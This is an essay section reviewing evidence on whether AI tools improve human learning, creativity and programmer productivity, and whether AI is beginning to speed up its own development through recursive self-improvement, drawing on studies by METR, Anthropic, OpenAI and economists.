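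*Coach not crutch* (2025) is evidence that people can learn more with less effort. People who practised writing with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised without it, yet improved more on a writing test a day later. They also improved more than people who had feedback from experienced human editors. In another of the experiments, people who only looked at a cover letter written by AI did as well as people who had practised with the tool. A cover letter follows a formula, so beginners can learn most of what they need from a good example. They would learn much less from a solved equation, because they can't see why someone chose each step. The result may not apply to work as open-ended as designing a new tool.

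Pooling the studies doesn't settle the question. Fan cites one analysis that found a large benefit from ChatGPT, but such analyses often include tests that people took with ChatGPT still available. Another analysis, limited to mathematics, found a smaller benefit and signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis, found no significant difference between short and long courses or between older and newer models. It attributes the similarity between models partly to tasks that older models could already do. The evidence from older models therefore still has some value, although most of these models were chat programs, not agents that carry out whole projects.

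### Is it still worth learning what the machine knows?

Even a student who could learn with AI may see little reason to. Gao represents this with a simple model. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. AI can solve those up to difficulty d, each with probability p, and none beyond. A student who studies to level a can solve everything up to a. If she stops below the machine's level, the share of problems she can solve with its help is

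a + p(d − a)

Suppose a machine can handle the easiest 75 percent of problems (d = 0.75) and gets 90 percent of those right (p = 0.9). A student who has learned nothing can already solve 67.5 percent of all problems by asking it. If she studies until she can solve the easiest half herself, that figure rises only to 72.5 percent, because the machine would have got most of those problems right. Learning to solve problems within the machine's range adds only a tenth (1 − p) as much as it would without AI, while learning to solve harder ones adds the full amount because the machine can't solve them.

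Gao concludes that students will split into two groups, with few people in between. Those who find learning easy will go well beyond the AI's level of skill and use it as a helper, while the rest will stop well below that level and use it to solve problems for them. More accurate AI makes the second group larger and less inclined to study, though this effect can reverse if AI makes advanced material much easier to learn. Students who overestimate the AI's accuracy study too little even by their own standards. Teachers can partly correct this by assigning more work that doesn't allow AI.

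In the model, students care only about how many problems they can solve, whereas many people learn because they are curious or want to be able to check the answers. The model still shows how a better tool can add to the burden of knowledge, because someone who wants to improve on the tool has to learn more of what the tool already covers before her own knowledge adds much.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish three skills and ask which keep their value once people have the tool. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out a step, such as doing a calculation or drawing a part. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice what could be improved. Payoff judgment is the ability to decide what to do with a prediction, such as choosing a treatment after a diagnosis.

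In their basic model, a designer finds another possible improvement with probability γ (gamma) each round, and the work ends when she fails to find one. If each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort it takes, the expected value of the whole project is

γM/(1 − γ)

Take two designers, with γ at 0.8 and 0.9, and let M be 10. The first can expect to make 4 improvements, worth 40, and the second 9, worth 90. A tool that raises M to 15 brings them to 60 and 135. Both gain, but the gap grows from 50 to 75. The tool replaces some of the skill needed to carry out each improvement and makes noticing improvements more valuable. Such a tool can reduce inequality at first, when it mainly helps people who are bad at carrying out improvements, and increase it later, when differences in judgment matter more.

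Payoff judgment is less certain to gain value. A better diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows what to do with it, but a doctor with a diagnostic program also puts less effort into the diagnosis. If she cuts her effort so much that the final diagnoses get worse, her judgment about what to do with them loses value too.

The basic model keeps γ fixed, but the experiments on skill call that assumption into question. If relying on the tool lowered the better designer's γ from 0.9 to 0.8, her total would fall from 90 without the tool to 60 with it, even though each improvement was worth 50% more. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured γ. But people often notice what needs improving while doing the work themselves, which is why Engelbart wanted toolmakers to use their own tools. A toolmaker who delegates the work has fewer chances to notice these things.

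### Why variety matters

Inventors often combine ideas that other people had kept apart, as Napier did with decimal numerals and astronomers' sines, or Shannon with Boolean algebra and switches. A society with more varied ideas has more combinations to try, and its members are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Suppose ten teams each try one idea for a better tool, and each idea has a 10 percent chance of working. If all ten ideas are different and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 65 percent. Now suppose an assistant raises each idea's chance to 15 percent, but the ten teams try only five different ideas. The chance that at least one works falls to about 56 percent, even though each idea is more likely to work.

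In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could get one opening idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest got none. Six hundred readers then rated the stories without knowing about the AI. They judged stories by writers who could get up to five ideas to be about 8 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful than stories written without AI. Usefulness included qualities such as being suitable for publication. But the stories written with AI were also roughly a tenth more similar to one another.

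Later experiments found the same with other tasks. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues reanalysed several brainstorming experiments and found that ideas produced with ChatGPT were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Several people using ChatGPT independently named theirs the "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while nobody in the group without ChatGPT duplicated anyone else's idea.

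However, the loss depends on how people get their ideas from AI. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) repeated the story experiment, but had the model write its suggestions in the roles of ten people with different backgrounds and tastes. The resulting stories were as varied as those written without AI. In an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 people saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before suggesting their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas were no more creative individually, but they were more varied as a group. So AI makes ideas more alike when many people ask the same model the same question and accept roughly its first suggestion, which is also the easiest way to use it.

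Programs can change a whole field's habits while leading everyone to adopt the same new ones. Go players made more new moves after superhuman programs appeared, but Shin and colleagues counted a move as new if nobody had played it before, which doesn't measure how much players differ from one another. If every professional copies the same move from the same program, the game changes without becoming more varied. Riedl and Bogert found that online chess players' choice of openings became less diverse after AI feedback arrived.

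### More papers on fewer topics

The largest study of AI use by scientists, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than the same number of papers that did not, and researchers who followed up on the same AI paper engaged with each other's work 22 percent less.

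This is probably because AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists apply them to questions where the data already exist. A field can make rapid progress on those questions while neglecting others that require new data.

These figures compare scientists who chose to use AI with scientists who did not, and the first group may always have been more ambitious or better funded. The records also go back to 1980, so "AI" here mostly means methods for analysing data and includes chat assistants only in recent years. The narrowing is also small. If AI does let scientists write three times as many papers, they could cover more topics in total even if each batch of papers covers slightly fewer. For invention, the lower engagement may be more worrying than the 4.63 percent narrowing, because people who work on the same subject without building on each other's results are less likely to combine them.

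### Assistants that ask instead of answer

*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of 56 people working on AI assistants that support thinking. Some of the designs challenge the user with questions or objections, and others give her a structure for sorting out her own ideas. Most are meant to help her through the steps of a problem instead of giving her a solution to check. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) recommends tools that organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user, but does not test any.

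*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025) demonstrates a prototype from Microsoft Research. In the demonstration, an employee of a drinks company has to write a proposal based on an industry report. The program shows her summaries, but she reads the important parts herself and outlines her argument. As she works, the program shows short comments, which Sarkar calls provocations, that point out fallacies, alternatives and counterarguments. She can answer or ignore these comments. The program drafts paragraphs only from her outline.

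In an experiment by Ian Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 24 people chose items for a shortlist in a spreadsheet with AI help. Provocations prompted people to question the AI's suggestions and think of other criteria. Their final choices were somewhat more varied, but Sarkar acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged arguments more accurately when an AI asked them a question about the reasoning than when it explained the answer. Both studies tested people while they were using the tool, so they show that it can get people to think more during a task, but not that people think better afterwards.

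Trials that measured learning suggest that AI assistants can withhold too much help. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who got only questions to reflect on revised 12.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those who also got specific advice. Beginners often don't know what to do with a question. In a trial with 334 economics students, a GPT-4 tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Some students had to read the textbook for ten minutes before they could use the tutor, but *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* credits unrestricted access with the benefit.

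People may also avoid the designs that help them most. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them decide first or wait for the recommendation. Participants followed bad advice less often, but they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. Those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most. Some AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding assistant, now have learning modes, but users have to switch them on. People with deadlines, including those who build AI tools, have good reason to leave them off.

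## Is AI speeding up the making of better AI and other thinking tools?

People who build AI tools are also among their heaviest users, so the feedback loop should be stronger in their work than almost anywhere else. But an assistant that writes code faster contributes to later tools only if somebody checks the code, a team releases a product, and that product helps in making the one after it. Researchers have measured the gains in coding speed fairly well, but they have hardly measured how much each product helps in making the next.

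### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

In the best-known early study of this question, AI slowed programmers down. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve, and most had known their project for years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

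The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on projects the programmers already knew very well, where an assistant can help least. Its most lasting result may be that people's beliefs differed from what happened, since much of the later evidence relies on such beliefs.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, which required participants to do some tasks without AI. METR (2026) found that more and more programmers refused to take part for that reason. Programmers also kept work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Both choices remove the cases where AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. It had also become difficult to measure the time spent on each task, because a programmer might supervise three AI agents on three tasks during the same hour.

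*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the data, estimated that AI made tasks 6 percent faster overall, and 12 percent faster where programmers had predicted it would save a lot of time. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). It is now changing the experiment's design and looking at alternatives, such as using software to analyse coding agents' transcripts.

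In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The increase over time is easier to believe than the size of the estimates, although respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later.

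### More code to check

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year with the help of AI, as measured by pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the main program. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026, the average active programmer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

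Other things also changed in that time, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after that programmer started using AI, adjusting for changes among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. A stricter method found an average effect of only about 14 percent, though they think it underestimates gains that grow with use. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so programmers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

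A programmer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, reached about 1.5 times its old level after three months, and doubled after nine. Anthropic released three new models between September 2025 and February 2026, so the data can't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from practice. If practice mattered most, new models were arriving before people could get the full benefit of the old ones. The gain was much larger in newer parts of the company's code than in older parts, where it was too small to be statistically reliable. This fits METR's 2025 result for mature projects.

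Code review did not keep up, as the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and reviewers commented on 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. AI programs reviewed 84 percent by the end, up from 19 percent. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI's work took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to acceptance.

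The code did not get obviously worse. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of repairs in the next two weeks. Some of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or problems may take longer to appear, for example if the code gradually becomes harder to understand and change. This company was close to an ideal case, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper limit for what other companies should expect.

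Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of 239 people, 78 percent of whom had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. These projects are closer to the feedback loop because they help people build AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that share hardly changed after coding agents arrived. But for contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", roughly people who direct many agents at once, the share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

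### From code to finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further along the chain. They used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active person in the same week one year earlier. They studied tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside her, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. This is how much each measure of output rose among people who used all of them:

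| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases that users could download rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do at each stage. If an agent writes the programmer's new editor in an afternoon, she still has to decide which features to keep, check that they work together and prepare a version that other people can install. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this work, so even unlimited code could not raise the number of releases above a fixed level.

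Part of the shrinkage may come from how output was measured. AI often uses more lines of code than a person would for the same job, so a 17-fold increase in lines overstates the gain. Counting releases can understate it, because each release counts as one however much it contains. If AI lets a team put twice as many improvements into each release, the real gain is larger than 1.3 times.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a growing share found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Either way, new tools for thought can't improve people's thinking until people use them. Finding users is less of a problem for a team that builds tools for itself, but the study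 left out most software of this kind.

### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies build tools for themselves, as Engelbart's laboratory did. Almost everything the public knows about the results comes from the companies, which chose what to measure and have products to sell.

In *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. Other evidence suggests that this increase does not amount to a fivefold gain in output, even though people now write only a fifth of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI produced about 90 percent of pull requests by the end, but output had roughly doubled at most.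 Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI writes 29 percent of the Python functions that American programmers produce, and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6 percent.

Favaro and Clark also reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. In Demirer's data, an even larger increase in lines came with only 30 percent more releases.

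In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes the main part while people supervise. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The index is more useful than a measure of typing alone because it also covers research, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share also does not translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with some of the remaining work, or lower, because supervision takes time.

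Staff at Anthropic estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) worked out what a gain in coding speed could mean for a researcher's work as a whole. The formula is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is how much more the researcher achieves, g is how much faster she codes, β is the share of her time that coding used to take, and σ again measures how far one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose coding took half her time and AI makes it four times as fast. If σ is 0, so that she needs code and other work in fixed proportions, she achieves 1.6 times as much. If σ is 1, she achieves twice as much, and if it is 2, she achieves 2.5 times as much, because she can then run many quick trials where she used to think carefully about one. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tried a range.

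Researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and writing the code sooner doesn't make those computers faster. So it isn't surprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. This finding is also self-reported, but it is more credible than the other figures because a company selling AI would probably prefer the opposite result.

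OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled person a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements, and people still set the research priorities. *Help Net Security* reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Agents like these can still be very useful, but they need supervision. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

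### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists try to combine such figures. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no increase in researchers or computer chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They split the feedback into three parts and multiply them. Growth speeds up if the result is above 1.

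The first part is the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Researchers have made AI algorithms about three times as efficient every year, so the same result needs a third of the computing. Research effort has also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. To keep up the pace, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles.

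Another part is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms get more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The third and least certain part is how much each extra point adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to pass the threshold. With the other two parts at 1 and 6.5, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

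They estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time and that the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey is correct, though they think it is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Doubling efficiency would then add 4.5 points of capability, which would increase research effort by about 48 percent. The next doubling needs 100 percent more effort to arrive as quickly, so people still have to supply the rest by hiring researchers and buying chips.

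Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The 9 percent figure is an average, so the recent rate could be higher. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate over those 8 would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. One estimate they list, which counts every kind of improvement, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to 7 percent a point. But if AI has made researchers only twice as productive, as METR's survey suggests, the average is about 4 percent a point, which is below both thresholds.

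The paper also suggests estimating the missing part from budgets. If a laboratory spends sensibly, the share of its budget that goes to running AI researchers should reflect how much they contribute. This reasoning, combined with older estimates of the extent to which better models can replace a larger number of AI researchers, puts the threshold at roughly half of the whole research budget or more. No laboratory publishes this share, but it is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Laboratories could settle much of the question by publishing a few figures of this kind, which the paper lists.

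Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by only 49.5 percent. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's power can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

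A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become much better at work that a computer can check automatically, such as making a training program run faster, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge. AI would then keep getting better but would not help historians or surgeons as much, and their thinking tools might improve no faster than before.

The calculation leaves out revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and could strengthen the loop, as in the model by Davidson and colleagues. It also leaves out politics, such as the local opposition that helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, write in a note on it that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

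### Amodei, Naam and Lambert

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether he is right depends partly on what he means by the term. According to the METR note, some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, and Ord uses it almost as broadly. Under this broad definition, recursive self-improvement has clearly begun. Amodei's colleagues Favaro and Clark reserve the term for AI that improves itself without people, so OpenAI's intern would not qualify.

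Anthropic's argument rests mainly on the trend in its figures. In 2025, Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project were better than human researchers' choices about half the time. By April 2026, a newer model's were better 64 percent of the time. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, and that if this continues, AI could do work in 2027 that takes a person weeks. Clark gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Amodei wants the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators into the laboratories. The case for these precautions doesn't depend on the loop already sustaining itself, since precautions taken after an acceleration begins might come too late.

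In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, an essay also from September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam found no sign that AI is speeding up AI development. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks from its own work as flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives his view some support. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, so coding agents can't have caused the change. Since April 2024, the score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear change of pace.

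However, AI could be contributing even if the pace of progress is steady. Chips also improved steadily for decades, but this took more and more researchers. If AI research is getting harder in the same way, AI assistants may be doing some of the extra work needed to keep progress at its present speed. Naam's evidence therefore counts strongly against an explosion that has already begun, but much less against a weak feedback loop.

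In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but expects the process to weaken considerably as it continues. One reason he gives is that AI is good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He also recalls that during his doctorate, people had high hopes for software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

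Lambert also doubts that laboratories can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three hundred useful tasks every day. AI could eventually take over the directing, but Lambert thinks it will run into the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Finally, he expects people to keep deciding who gets the most expensive computers, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

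These are the judgements of someone who trains models, and he offers few measurements. His point about directing agents fits the evidence that reviewers were already falling behind when AI had only doubled or tripled the amount of work. His argument that AI lacks the judgement of good researchers is weaker if Anthropic's results on research decisions hold up outside the company.

Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. As with chess ratings, this depends on the scale. A steady gain of 15 points a year on Epoch's index is linear, but it becomes exponential when Cunningham and colleagues convert the index into a measure of capability. Lambert and Amodei could therefore both look back on a decade of steady gains and think they had been right. They would disagree about the outcome only if the yearly gain in points kept growing.

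### Whose improvement is it?

People limit the speed of the loop because they have to learn each new tool. In a study by He and colleagues, programmers needed about nine months to double their output. If an AI agent builds and uses the next tool, nobody has to spend those months learning, and a round can take only as long as running the experiments and training the model. But this also takes people out of the process, so a loop that began with people improving how they think could become one in which machines improve machines.

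One can reasonably argue that this is still augmentation. People choose the goals at OpenAI, and by Anthropic's own index Claude leads only about a quarter of the work. Engelbart treated a person and her tools as a single system, and a researcher who directs forty agents can do more than she could alone. Directing them is a contribution, just as an architect contributes to a building by designing it, even though others build it. If AI does the routine work, the researcher may also have more time to notice what needs improving.

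The case against calling this augmentation is that, by definition, the person must do part of the thinking, and a reviewer who approves a change without reading it does none. At He's company, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Some of them had surely read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but they had twice as many pull requests to review as before. The idea of the extended mind does little to answer this objection, because Otto wrote his notebook entries himself, while a researcher who trusts code that no person has read is relying on something more like a colleague than a memory.

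The comparison with an architect also becomes weaker as AI improves, because it depends on the architect making the most important decisions. If 64 percent of the time a model already chooses a better next step in a research project than people do, some of those decisions are moving to the model too.

Researchers could test whether AI is helping people build better tools or replacing them by removing the people and seeing whether the next tool is worse, much as they test a person's skill by removing the tool. At OpenAI, the next tool would still be worse, judging by how often people have to step in. At He's company, removing the most hurried reviewers might not affect most changes, and nobody knows how many of the remaining changes would matter.

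Even if AI made all the tools, they could still augment the people who use them. A historian might understand her sources much better with an assistant that no human designed. She already depends on other people to make her tools, so the change might seem small to her. It would be much larger for programmers, who have been able to improve their own tools whenever the old ones annoyed them and have learned a lot about programming by doing so.
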